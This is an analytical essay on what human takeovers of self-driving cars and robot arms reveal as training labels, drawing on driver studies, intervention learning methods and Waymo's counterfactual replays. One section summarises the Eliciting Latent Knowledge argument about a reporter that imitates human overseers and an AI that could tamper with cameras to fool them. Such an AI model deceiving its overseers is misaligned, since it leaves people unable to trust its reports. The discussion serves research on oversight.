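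This fits the idea that people take over when a car fails to brake when they would have. It does not rule out danger, since a car that brakes later than a person would may well be less safe. Adding excess looming also improved prediction only slightly, raising the chance that the model ranked a disengagement above a non-event from 75.6% to 76.5%. Wang and Zhou caution that excess looming does not measure what any particular driver expects.

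### What moves the threshold

Personal thresholds are hard to observe, but a statistical model can estimate them from what drivers do. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous-discrete choices of control transitions and speed regulations*, studied 23 people using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead, on a busy freeway in Munich. Their model gives each driver a lowest and a highest acceptable level of felt risk:

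| Felt risk | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| Above the highest acceptable level | Switches the system off or lowers its target speed |
| Within the acceptable range | Leaves the system alone |
| Below the lowest acceptable level | Presses the accelerator or raises the target speed |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the view that takeovers are signs of danger. A driver who overrides the system for going too slowly takes control because the situation feels too safe. *Modelling decisions of control transitions*, a fuller account of the research, bases this explanation on risk allostasis theory, which holds that drivers try to keep their feeling of risk within a preferred range.

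Across 23,568 seconds of driving, the estimated feeling of risk was higher when the gap was short, when the car was approaching a slower vehicle and when other vehicles were about to cut in. Drivers who scored as patient and careful on a questionnaire accepted a narrower range of risk. The thresholds also shifted with the time since the driver had switched the system on, so the same driver can label the same scene differently. Varotto and colleagues inferred the feeling of risk from the same actions it is supposed to explain, rather than measuring it directly, so the study shows that a threshold model fits drivers' behaviour but doesn't establish that they decide this way.

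Trust also changes over time. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a review of research on drivers and automation, notes that failures and takeovers themselves affect trust. The takeovers in a log are therefore not independent of one another. A driver who has just been frightened may take over early for the rest of the afternoon, but may be much more relaxed after a month without incident. Feng also separates trust from readiness, because a person can be happy to let the car drive while being unable to take back control. A month with few takeovers might reflect a good system, a trusting overseer or an inattentive one.

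Experience can even change why people take over. In pilot tests for *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), people new to a speed-control system used it cautiously and began correcting it to suit their taste only after they got used to it. They were also more cautious on unfamiliar roads. A developer who combines data from a driver's first and tenth weeks may therefore be mixing takeovers made out of nervousness with takeovers made out of impatience. Neither Feng's review nor these pilot tests quantify how far trust or experience moves the threshold for taking over.

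### Mandatory and voluntary takeovers

Some takeovers are built into a system's design. Ordinary cruise control does not respond to red lights, so the driver must brake. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) calls such takeovers mandatory. It calls a takeover voluntary if the system could have carried on but the driver chose to step in. If takeovers mostly marked danger, voluntary ones should be a small minority.

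It is difficult to tell whether alarm prompted a takeover without asking the driver. Schwager and colleagues describe two attempts to classify takeovers from recordings collected by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yang and colleagues grouped 739 takeovers by 16 Tesla and Cadillac drivers into normal, braking, accelerating and evasive ones. Gershon and colleagues sorted 428 disengagements involving 14 Cadillac drivers by whether the reason concerned strategy, a manoeuvre or control of the vehicle. Neither team had statements from the drivers, so both had to infer motives from behaviour. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) adds personal comfort and enjoyment of being actively involved, two motives that are hard to see in a recording.

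In a 2024 study by Schwager and colleagues, Porsche employees commuted for a week in a test car that controlled its speed while they steered. After each intervention, they recorded a voice note saying what they had done and why. The usable data came from 17 people, who intervened 3,335 times in 92.8 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes. The shares below weight each driver equally.

| Reason | Share of interventions | Example |
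|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | Driving a little above the speed limit |
| Limits of the system | 27.7% | Braking to give way or for a red light |
| Wrong input data | 12.3% | Correcting for a vehicle the sensors had missed |
| Other, accidental or unknown | about 6% | Touching a control unintentionally |

More than half of the interventions were voluntary. The most common kind was a change of speed on a straight road, usually because the driver wanted to go slightly faster than the law allowed. A model trained to treat such moments as signs of impending harm would learn almost the opposite of what they indicate. In about a fifth of all interventions, the driver only used a lever to adjust the set speed on a straight road, which left the system in control, so these were not takeovers.

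The danger view does fit the mandatory takeovers, such as braking for a red light. Many of the corrections of wrong data may also have prevented harm. But a takeover label alone does not distinguish these cases from those in which the driver only wanted to brake later.

Six of the 17 drivers accounted for over 80% of the interventions to brake later for a lower speed limit, and two never raised the set speed above the limit. With so few people, replacing three or four could have changed the overall shares considerably. The drivers were also commuters in cars that leave a lot to the driver. A trained safety driver is less likely to take over just to go faster, though Google's instructions show that comfort can also affect a safety driver's decision to take over.

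The 2026 study by Schwager and colleagues had no mandatory takeovers. In a simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove a 4.5-kilometre country road where the speed-control system was designed to handle every situation. They still had an intervention in effect for 54.68% of the driving time, including periods when they had changed the set speed, or 22.32% counting only their use of the pedals.

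The researchers then had the system learn from the interventions. They started each pedal correction up to three seconds earlier than the driver had, because people react late. They also averaged the driver's speed with the system's original speed, because people tend to overreact. With the adapted speeds, the total fell to 22.97% and the pedal figure to 12.04%, and 34 of the 43 participants were more satisfied than before. Everyone drove the original system first, so practice may explain some of the change.

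No part of the procedure was meant to make the car safer, and the adapted system could exceed the speed limit if a driver had done so. Interventions fell by more than half because the car now drove more as each person wanted. This is hard to explain if an intervention measures danger. It fits the alarm view better, but only if "alarm" means any judgement that it is time to take control, since someone who wants to go faster is not alarmed in the everyday sense.

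On real roads, Schwager and colleagues would apply their method only to voluntary takeovers, which a classifier would first pick out. They report that neural networks have done this on the commuting data. A developer who wants to predict harm could instead use the classifier to keep only the mandatory takeovers, but this would discard any voluntary takeover in which the driver had noticed a real hazard that the system was supposed to handle.

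### What a reporter learns from human judgements

Even a perfectly filtered set of takeovers would consist of human judgements. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, argues that training on human judgements can produce a reporter that imitates people's conclusions.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, has learned to predict what the vault's cameras will show after any series of actions. To do this well, it has to represent what is happening in the vault, including things the cameras miss. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage looks fine, but the predictor's internal states may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train a reporter, which reads those states, to answer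 truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious method is to have people label scenarios they understand and train the reporter to give the same answers. Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct reporter reads the diamond's location from the predictor's states, while a human-simulating reporter predicts what a person watching the cameras would conclude. When asked about the diamond in the case of the thief's picture, the direct reporter would output "gone" and the human-simulating one "safe".

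Training could favour the human-simulating reporter for two further reasons. If people were fooled in some of the training cases, their wrong labels penalise the direct reporter but not the one that imitates them. Training may also favour whichever reporter is easier to compute, and the predictor might represent the world so differently from people that translating its terms is harder than modelling a person. Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies, such as helping people to label harder cases and penalising complicated reporters, and describe a situation in which each could fail. This worst-case argument shows only that training can produce a human-simulating reporter.

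Much of this applies to takeovers. The overseer, like the person watching the cameras, sees only part of the scene. When she misjudges the scene, her takeovers match the human-simulating reporter's answers better than the direct reporter's.

Takeovers are in one respect worse labels than those for the vault scenarios. People labeling the vault scenarios are trying to say whether the diamond is there, and the developer can give them time and drop the cases they are unsure about. Google's drivers had only seconds to decide, and they were instructed to act precisely when they were unsure. A model that reproduces the overseer's alarm is therefore doing what such data trains it to do, rather than cheating.

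Other parts of the argument apply poorly here. It assumes that the predictor already contains knowledge of the harm, but LaND and Kuhn's classifiers were trained directly on disengagements and may contain no knowledge of danger beyond the cues that predict disengagements. The robot-arm monitor that Liu and colleagues built is closer to the vault example, because its failure classifier takes the latent states of a separate dynamics model as input. But those states summarise camera images and the arm's position, which a person standing beside the robot can mostly see.

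A model may also be unable to simulate the overseer well. If it receives only the front camera's images, it has no information about what she saw in the mirrors or whether she was looking at the road. It learns an average over overseers rather than a simulation of a particular person.

Deception is also less of a worry on the road. In the vault, the AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage, and may find some that interfere with the cameras. A test car cannot alter what the overseer sees through the windscreen. Systems that learn to avoid takeovers, such as LaND, have a weak form of the same problem, because they are not penalized for harm that the overseer cannot see. But most harm on the road becomes visible eventually, even if only as a dent, so a developer can check a takeover model against other evidence. In the hardest version of the vault problem, no observation would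 ever expose the wrong answer.

### Alarm as evidence of danger

Someone who trains on takeovers can accept most of this and still reply that a skilled overseer's alarm is good evidence of danger. People are right to leave a building when a smoke detector goes off, even though it detects particles rather than fire. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the overseer takes over when there is danger than when there isn't.

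Suppose harm is coming in 10 of 10,000 moments, and a skilled overseer takes over in 8 of those 10 and in 40 of the other 9,990. The probability of harm is 1 in 1,000 at a randomly chosen moment, but 8 in 48, or 1 in 6, when the overseer takes over. Takeovers are therefore strong evidence of danger, because harm is about 170 times as likely when one occurs, even though five in six are unnecessary.

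Research on perceived risk gives this reply some support. The Nissan test drivers in Kolekar and colleagues' study often complained when the car really was close to the kerb. In the takeovers that Wang and Zhou analysed, drivers braked harder when they were closing faster on the vehicle ahead (a rank correlation of 0.61), so the strength of their response reflected physical conditions.

In the Munich freeway study, Varotto and colleagues represented drivers' expectations by the number of vehicles that actually cut in during the following three seconds. This number helped predict whether drivers would intervene, so the drivers seem to have sensed when a car was about to move over. If so, their alarm contained information about the near future that measuring the present gap would have missed, and a model trained on their takeovers might learn the same early cues.

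People become good at judging risk when they find out whether they were right, and a takeover usually prevents that. A safety driver who brakes for a cyclist doesn't learn whether the car would have braked on its own. If nothing bad follows, the takeover will feel justified whether or not it was needed. Years of supervising can therefore make a driver more confident without making him better at predicting what the car would have done. Companies could correct this by showing drivers simulated replays of their takeovers in which the car continues on its own.

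## The view that a takeover is a verdict on the robot's policy

On this view, an overseer compares what the robot is about to do with what they would do themselves, and takes over when the robot's way looks worse. Worse can mean more dangerous, but it can also mean slower, rougher or pointless, so a takeover does not necessarily mean that harm is near. For example, a safety driver might take over because the car is braking late and hard for a cyclist and he would do it better, even if he never doubts that the car will brake.

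The case for this view is strongest where the robot can hardly hurt anyone. A person teaching a robot arm to unfold a cloth has little to fear from it, but still takes over when it pulls at the wrong corner. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which describes a system for teaching robots by trial and error, lists both "unsafe" and "unproductive" exploration as occasions for human help. Both get the same label in a log of takeovers. The view also accounts for the Porsche employees who intervened to drive a little faster and were probably not alarmed. Finally, researchers have built training methods on the assumption that takeovers reveal faults in a policy, and robots trained this way have learned difficult tasks.

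### The overseer's choice as a formula

Models of human choice offer a simple way to write the comparison down:

P(takeover) = sigmoid(β (V_overseer − V_robot))

sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

V_overseer is how well the overseer expects things to go if they take control now, and V_robot is how well they expect things to go if the robot carries on. Both are totals of everything the overseer cares about, such as time, comfort and damage. The constant β measures how closely the decision follows the difference between the two values. If β is 0, the overseer has a 50% chance of taking over regardless of the difference. If β is very large, they take over whenever they expect to do even slightly better than the robot.

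Suppose a robot arm is loading glasses into a dishwasher. The overseer counts each second as a loss of 1 point and a broken glass as a loss of 1,000. The robot is slow but safe. It needs another 60 seconds and has a 0.1% chance of breaking a glass, so V_robot is −60 − 1 = −61. The overseer would need 20 seconds and have the same chance of breaking a glass, so V_overseer is −21. With β at 0.1, the 40-point difference gives a takeover probability of sigmoid(4), or about 98%.

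A second robot needs only 20 seconds but has a 4.1% chance of breaking a glass, so its value is also −61 and the overseer is just as likely to take over. The takeover label is the same for both robots, although the second is 41 times as likely as the slow one to break a glass.

If the overseer and the robot are equally good, the formula predicts a takeover half the time, but real people mostly leave such a robot alone. The usual fix is to subtract a penalty for the effort of taking over, as *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) does in a closely related model. With a penalty of 20 points, the probability of a takeover is 88% for the slow robot and 12% for a robot as good as the overseer.

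The formula also implies that some dangerous moments will produce no takeover. If a child runs into the road and the car is already braking as hard as its tyres allow, a driver who understands this has no reason to take over, because the difference in value is zero even though the danger is high. On the danger view, the missing takeover would be an error by the overseer, but on the verdict view it is sensible.

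One might object that the formula can fit any pattern of takeovers. If the overseer cares only about harm and could always prevent it, the difference in value rises and falls with danger, and the verdict view becomes the same as the danger view. If the values are chosen to fit the takeovers, no log could be evidence against the model. Testing the model requires a measure of value that does not come from the takeovers.

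### Copying the correction

The most cautious way to use a takeover is intervention-based imitation learning, which ignores why the person took over and trains the robot's policy on the corrections they made.

It began as a remedy for a weakness of behavioural cloning. A policy that copies demonstrations makes small mistakes, which lead to situations the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes bigger mistakes. DAgger, a method from 2011, lets the robot reach those situations and asks an expert what the right action would have been in each. People find this hard, partly because the robot does not carry out their answers, so they cannot feel whether they steered too much or too little. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the person take over whenever they judge it necessary and keep control until they choose to hand it back. The "HG" stands for human-gated. The training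 data are then:

demonstrations + { (observation, human action) : the human has control }

The policy learns to reproduce the human action for each observation, then drives again and receives more corrections. The training set excludes all data recorded while the robot was in control.

The policies had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. All of them began with 10,000 recorded actions by a human driver and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either DAgger or behavioural cloning. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that so little driving on the real car is weak evidence.

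They did use the timing of the takeovers to set a safety threshold. Their policy is a group of neural networks, and they measure doubt by how much the networks' outputs disagree. The system logs this doubt at every takeover and sets the threshold at the mean of the last quarter of the log. Situations with doubt above the threshold count as unsafe. In simulation, the trained policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from situations below the threshold and 7.5 when it started from similar situations above it.

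This is better evidence about danger than most tests in this field, because the researchers counted collisions rather than further takeovers. But the networks' disagreement ranks the situations, and the takeovers only set the cut-off. The result shows that this driver's takeovers set a useful cut-off, but not that a model trained to predict takeovers would have found the same dangerous situations.

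A robot that learns only from corrections can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to avoid it. For example, it might drive towards the kerb on every run and then swerve back as its teacher did. Its training loss would be zero because it copies every correction perfectly, but the person would still have to take over every time. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example of this kind to show that HG-DAgger can fail in this way.

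### Learning from the timing

Spencer and colleagues address this by treating the timing of a takeover as information too. They assume that the overseer has in mind a set of situations and actions that are good enough. As long as the robot stays within this set, the overseer leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves the set, the overseer takes over and brings it back.

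The policy uses a learned cost Q(s, a) for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and always picks the cheapest action. The takeover log puts three kinds of constraint on this cost, where B is a fixed boundary between acceptable and bad:

| Part of the log | Constraint | Penalty if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Robot control with no takeover soon after | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| The last steps before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
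| The human's correction | Q(s, a) lower than for any other action | sum over other actions a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

Training minimises the sum of these penalties. The method reduces to HG-DAgger without the first two rows. Without the third, it can learn from an emergency stop button, since it no longer requires the action the human would have taken instead.

The experiments used a one-tenth-scale model car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres by looking about three metres ahead. The researchers labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They based this number on how far ahead the car plans rather than on the driver's reaction time, reasoning that a car usually considers a bad situation for that many steps before getting into it.

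On a sharp right turn, behavioural cloning had still not learned to avoid collisions after 1,680 recorded expert actions. The new method needed 311, and the older HG-DAgger needed only 223. But after further training, the HG-DAgger policy weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human driver. This makes sense, because people's corrections are jerky and HG-DAgger is trained on little else.

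The human expert in these trials was told to intervene both to avoid collisions and to prevent jerky steering. A takeover could therefore mean that the car was about to hit a wall or only that it was driving unpleasantly, and the 15 steps before it counted as "bad" in either case. This suits the aim of producing a car that nobody needs to correct. But a developer who used the same steps as examples of impending harm would be mixing dangerous driving with driving that was only unpleasant.

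Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) go further in *RLIF* and do not train the policy to imitate the overseer. They point out that a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision, and a policy that imitates this learns to slam on the brakes rather than to avoid such situations. Because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, they train on the overseer's decision to step in and do not rely on the quality of the correction.

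Their method is reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The algorithm values an action by the rewards that follow, with later ones counting slightly less, so earlier actions that lead to a takeover are penalized too. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, an action that makes a takeover inevitable 20 steps later has a value of −0.99²⁰, or about −0.82. The developer doesn't have to choose how long before a takeover to start penalizing actions, since the algorithm learns which earlier actions made it likely.

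This requires overseers whose timing is informative. Luo and colleagues simulated an overseer that follows a version of the choice model. It steps in about 95% of the time when its action would be better than the robot's by more than a set margin, and about 5% of the time otherwise. They compared it with one that steps in at random. In the table, a reference expert scores 100, and each figure is an average over strong, middling and weak overseers.

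| Simulated task | RLIF, overseer compares values | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Walking on two legs | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| Hopping on one leg | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

The gap between the first two columns shows how much the timing contributes. When a weak overseer's own hopping scored about 15, HG-DAgger reached 25 and RLIF reached 108, so takeovers by an overseer that could not hop were enough to teach a robot to hop.

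A theoretical result explains how this is possible. The overseer has one policy for acting, worth V_exp, and judges the robot by the standard of another, worth V_ref. If V* is the value of the best possible policy, then under the paper's assumptions

V* − V_learned ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the margin the overseer tolerates, ε is how often the learned policy's actions differ from the overseer's, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With V* at 100, V_ref at 95, V_exp at 60, δ at 0.5, ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the last term is 5, so the learned policy falls at most 10 points short of the best. The corresponding limit for DAgger uses V_exp but not V_ref, and is 45 points. These are worst cases, but they show why a robot can still learn well from an overseer who has good judgement but acts clumsily.

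The simulations are partly circular as evidence for the verdict view. The artificial overseer takes over because of a difference in value, so its takeovers naturally contain information about value. When the researchers gave it a less accurate estimate of value, the robots learned less. Luo and colleagues therefore also had a human operator supervise a real arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance in 20 minutes, with a 100% success rate, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. Neither task put anyone in danger, so anything the arm learned from the takeovers was mostly about doing the job properly.

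Results for cars were less encouraging. *Autonomous Driving* (2021), a thesis, used a driving simulator to test a form of negative learning from safety-driver interventions, loosely modelled on reinforcement learning. The method had a small but promising effect. The thesis also warns of overfitting when many of the interventions are alike.

### Weighting the record

Sirius, the system that the robot-arm monitor described earlier extends, takes a middle course. It copies actions, as HG-DAgger does, but decides how much to copy each one from its place before, during or after a correction. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, sort every recorded step into one of four classes and train the policy to maximise

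Σ w(class) × log π(action | situation)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. The weight of a class is the share it should have in training divided by its actual share in the data. Corrections should make up half, and the steps just before a takeover nothing. Demonstrations keep the share they have, and ordinary robot steps get the rest. For a made-up data set, the weights would be:

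| Class | Share of the data | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Human corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Steps just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 55% | 20% | 0.36 |

"Just before" means the last 15 robot actions, or about two seconds, the operator's average time to react to undesired behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe these actions as low in quality because the operator believed the robot was about to fail. A weight of zero is milder than the penalties in RLIF, because it removes these actions from the examples the policy imitates without training the policy to avoid them.

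After three rounds of use and retraining, Sirius had success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than earlier methods. When the researchers treated the steps before a takeover like any others the robot took, success fell in the simulated tasks. The operators had therefore taken over after behaviour that was worse than average to copy. This is decent evidence for the verdict view, though each task had only one operator, and the researchers say the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

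They also tried reinforcement learning on the same records, with a reward of 0.25 for steps during a correction and −0.25 for steps before one, but it did poorly. One difficulty is that the overseer always rescued the task, so every recorded run ended in success, and an algorithm that learns from outcomes had few failures to compare with the successes.

Sa and colleagues' sandwich robot also uses this kind of weighting, but its failure detector can change the weight gradually within a run instead of dropping it to zero at a fixed time.

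### Do real overseers choose this way?

*Q-OIL* comes closest to independently testing the choice model. Its eight participants produced about 200,000 recorded steps in 24 training runs. For each task, the researchers separately trained a strong policy on the task's own reward, which let them measure how good any situation or action was without using the takeovers.

They first checked whether people took over when the robot's current action was much worse than the best one. It was not so: the ratio between the two values was almost the same whether or not somebody took over. What did differ was recent progress, which, as noted earlier, was slower before takeovers. The researchers' own model makes a takeover likely whenever

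V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

so that a robot which has gained too little over the last *k* steps, or has lost ground, gets corrected. Used as an artificial overseer, this model ranked six training methods in exactly the order that real people did, and a model based on the current action agreed less well. That is a good result, but there are only six methods to rank, and the researchers had tuned *k* and δ on human data.

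I think the test counts against only one version of the choice model. *Q-OIL* measures the value of an action by assuming that the robot will behave perfectly from the next step on, so an arm that hovers over a bowl loses only a moment at each step, however long it hovers. But V_robot in the choice model is the value of letting this robot carry on, which is very low if the robot will hover forever. An overseer cannot know this at first, but can guess it after ten seconds without progress. People who compare the robot with themselves, and who learn about the robot by watching it, would therefore take over when progress stalls. The objection does apply to the artificial overseer in RLIF, because it judges single actions.

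More awkwardly for the view, the participants' corrections were worse than their demonstrations and did not reliably improve the situation. Where people had stepped in, the fully trained robot's action was on average at least as good as the human's. One reason is that many tasks have several solutions. If the robot is going to grasp a peg from the left and the overseer prefers the right, they may correct a plan that would have worked. The verdict is the overseer's opinion of the policy and, like an alarm, it can be wrong.

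When four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the time available, and HG-DAgger learned something but leaned too heavily on imperfect corrections. The researchers' own method did best. It gives a bonus reward for the human's actions, to encourage the robot to explore what the person did. An ordinary algorithm would also pass part of that bonus back to the steps before the takeover, and so teach the robot to get into trouble in order to be helped. The researchers prevent this by learning two estimates of value:

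target for the task estimate = task reward + γ × next task estimate

target for the optimistic estimate = task reward + bonus + γ × next task estimate

The policy follows the optimistic estimate, but only the task estimate passes value back to earlier steps. The steps before a takeover therefore receive neither a bonus nor a penalty for leading to it. In tests without this separation, success fell as the bonus grew.

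### What silence means

Nobody takes over during most moments in a log, so the meaning of those moments matters. Spencer and colleagues count them as approval. Korkmaz and Bıyık also treat the choice not to step in as information about how good the robot's action was. HG-DAgger discards these moments, and Sirius copies them at a reduced weight. Reading them as approval is reasonable if overseers pay attention and compare the robot with themselves, and the smoother driving of Spencer and colleagues' model car suggests that they contain useful information.

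An overseer may also fail to take over because she is looking at her phone. Suppose 5% of moments are bad, and an overseer who is watching takes over at 95% of the bad ones and 1% of the others. If she watches 90% of the time, only 0.8% of the moments without a takeover are bad. If she watches half the time, 2.7% are. The absence of a takeover still makes a bad moment less likely than the original 5%, but a method that labels every such moment "good enough" now produces more than three times as many wrong labels. Nothing in the log distinguishes the two overseers unless something also records where they were looking.

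A fault may also be too small to be worth correcting. In the dishwasher example with a 20-point penalty for taking over, a robot that is 10 points worse than the overseer has a 27% chance of a takeover. An overseer who lets the robot continue has not approved of its behavior and might complain if asked. When Spencer and colleagues varied the tolerance of an artificial overseer, the robot learned best at an intermediate level. A very strict overseer took a lot of expert time and kept the robot from visiting varied situations, while a very tolerant one gave it almost nothing to learn from. In a separate racing simulation, the artificial overseer scored similar-looking scenes very differently, which limited what the robot could learn. The researchers expect a novice human to have a similar effect.

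If people wait to see whether a robot is stuck before they take over, as *Q-OIL*'s finding about progress suggests, they won't intervene during the first seconds of being stuck. A method that counts the absence of a takeover as approval will label those seconds as good behaviour, unless its window before the takeover is long enough to include them.

Instead of treating silence as approval, a system can ask the overseer. In *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) trained a network to tell an expert's actions from the robot's. If the robot's actions look unlike the expert's for several consecutive steps, the robot stops and the system asks the overseer whether the robot was going to fail. A "no" expresses approval, or at least a considered opinion, and makes the system slower to stop next time. A takeover that the system did not foresee makes it quicker to stop. But the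 robot has to stop and wait for an answer, which is fine for an arm moving slowly over a table but unacceptable on a motorway.

Showing people the robot's plan also helps. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the overseer sees a preview of the robot's next movement, overlaid on the real workspace, before the robot makes it. Letting the movement go ahead is then a clearer sign of approval than failing to interrupt one that has already begun. If the overseer takes over, the system pairs the robot's unexecuted plan with what the person did from the same position over the same length of time, and trains the policy to prefer the person's version. This is about as close as a takeover gets to a plain verdict, because the two options share a starting point and the overseer has seen the one they rejected.

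### The steps before a takeover in recent systems

The newest systems mostly agree that a correction is worth learning from. They differ on the steps that led up to it.

| Method | Steps just before a takeover | The human's correction |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Copied |
| Spencer and colleagues | Last 15 labelled bad | Copied |
| RLIF | Last one gets a reward of −1 | Kept as experience |
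| Sirius | Last 15 ignored | Copied with extra weight |
| *Q-OIL* | Ordinary task reward, no bonus | Rewarded and lightly copied |

*OopsieRecover* (2026) corrects robots controlled by large vision-language models. It keeps a fixed number of steps before each takeover as evidence of the behaviour that prompted it, and treats the human's actions as the preferred way to continue. The human also says what kind of correction it was, which is similar to the record of intent that Gao and colleagues recommend.

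Many current policies output a whole sequence of actions at a time, which complicates the labelling. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) counts a sequence as fully labelled by the human teacher only if the human had control at every step. With sequences of 16 actions, a correction lasting 20 steps yields five complete examples. A sequence that starts one step before the takeover includes an action by the robot, so it does not go into the set of corrections. Short corrections, which may well be the urgent ones, can drop out altogether.

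*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) directly tests which steps should count as positive. The system adds small learned adjustments to a robot's existing policy, and a gate decides when to switch them on. The researchers trained one gate on the states during human corrections and another on the robot-controlled states just before them. In ten runs without human help, the gate trained on corrections never switched the adjustments on, while the other did in all ten. This is probably because a robot on its own does not get into the situations that arise while a human is steering it. On a marker-insertion task, the gate trained on the earlier steps identified 17 of 36 takeovers in new data. Its average precision was 0.137, compared with about 0.037 for guessing.

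The steps before a takeover contain a usable signal, though a weak one here, about one particular policy. Once the robot has learned to insert the marker, it no longer needs help when it has the same view of the marker, and the old labels are out of date. Kelly and colleagues therefore used only the last quarter of their log, where the takeovers came from policies most like the final one. Danger also changes with the policy, but a verdict depends on the overseer's skill as well. An operator who is clumsy with the remote control has little reason to take over from a mediocre robot. After a month of practice she may take over much more often, although the robot and the danger are the same.

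## Whether harm would have followed without the takeover

To estimate whether a takeover prevented harm, a developer can run a counterfactual replay, as Waymo did after the collision on El Camino Real. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) explains how Waymo does this and reports what it found for a year of test driving near Phoenix, Arizona.

### How a replay works

Schwall and colleagues explain the method with a hypothetical case. A Waymo car is approaching a crosswalk with another vehicle behind it. The software detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk and starts to slow down. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over, and returns to the original speed.

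The replay restarts the self-driving software from just before the takeover. The simulator gives it the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at that moment, along with the recorded sensor data, and calculates how the car would have moved. In this case, the simulated car slows a lot for the pedestrian. Waymo ran the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would probably have done better, but the results would have been misleading because engineers had already used the same disengagements to improve it.

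The simulator then compares the simulated car's path with the recorded positions of other road users. If the car never overlaps with any of them, the replay ends and Waymo counts no contact. In the crosswalk case, the simulated car may well overlap with the vehicle behind it. That driver never slowed down, because the takeover made it unnecessary, so the recorded vehicle can pass through the back of the simulated one.

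A real driver would probably have braked, so when there is an overlap, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded movements with those of a model of human collision avoidance. The modelled person responds to unexpected events, such as the car ahead braking, by braking or swerving within human limits after a response time. Waymo calibrated these models on recorded collisions and near-collisions from everyday driving, and has separate ones for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. If the modelled driver stops in time, the overlap disappears and Waymo again counts no contact.

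If the two still collide, Waymo estimates the severity from the object the car hit, the speed and the angle. It uses a standard scale from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (critical injuries possible). S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse.

As Schwall and colleagues describe it, the human model runs only after the simulator finds an overlap, so it can only rule out collisions the simulator has already found. Suppose a cyclist is about to ride in front of the car, and the operator takes over and sounds the horn. The cyclist stops. In the replay nobody sounds the horn, but the cyclist still stops because the simulator uses the recorded movements. It finds no overlap and so counts no contact, even though the horn may have prevented a crash.

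### How often the replay ends in contact

Google published replay results in the disengagement report it filed in December 2015. Between September 2014 and November 2015, it had 341 disengagements that California required it to report. The system started 272 of them after detecting a fault, and drivers started the other 69 for safety. When Google replayed the drivers' takeovers, the simulated car made contact with something in 13 cases. If harm means contact, the precision of these takeovers as labels is

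precision = 13 / 69 ≈ 19%

Google still called the other 56 safety-significant because its replays showed behaviour that would have been a concern with nobody at the wheel, such as misreading a traffic light, failing to yield properly to a pedestrian or breaking a traffic law. This standard is reasonable, since a car that runs a red light at an empty junction hits nothing but will eventually kill someone if it keeps doing so. If harm includes such behaviour, all 69 takeovers were correct labels, but only because Google used the same standard to select the 69.

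Because of that selection, the 19% is also weak evidence of drivers' raw judgement. Waymo (2016), in its disengagement report for the following year, said it used replays to determine which events had safety significance. The full log also included routine disengagements and was far larger. If it held 5,000 disengagements for the period (Google gave no exact number) and the same 13 would have ended in contact, the precision of the unfiltered log would be about 0.3%.

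The 272 disengagements that the system started are harder to judge. Triggers included a broken wire between the main and backup systems and inconsistent sensor readings. A replay would have to reproduce the fault as well as the traffic. It is also unclear what "the system keeps control" would mean when the system is handing control back.

Schwall and colleagues counted every disengagement. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a trained operator in the driver's seat. The replays ended in contact 29 times, and in more than 99.9% of disengagements they did not. They did not publish the number of disengagements, but if this percentage covers the same driving, the total must satisfy

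29 / total < 0.001, so total > 29,000

The cars left autonomous mode at least once every 210 miles on average, while a replay ended in contact about once every 210,000 miles. A model that predicted these disengagements perfectly would raise more than 1,000 alerts for every contact in a replay.

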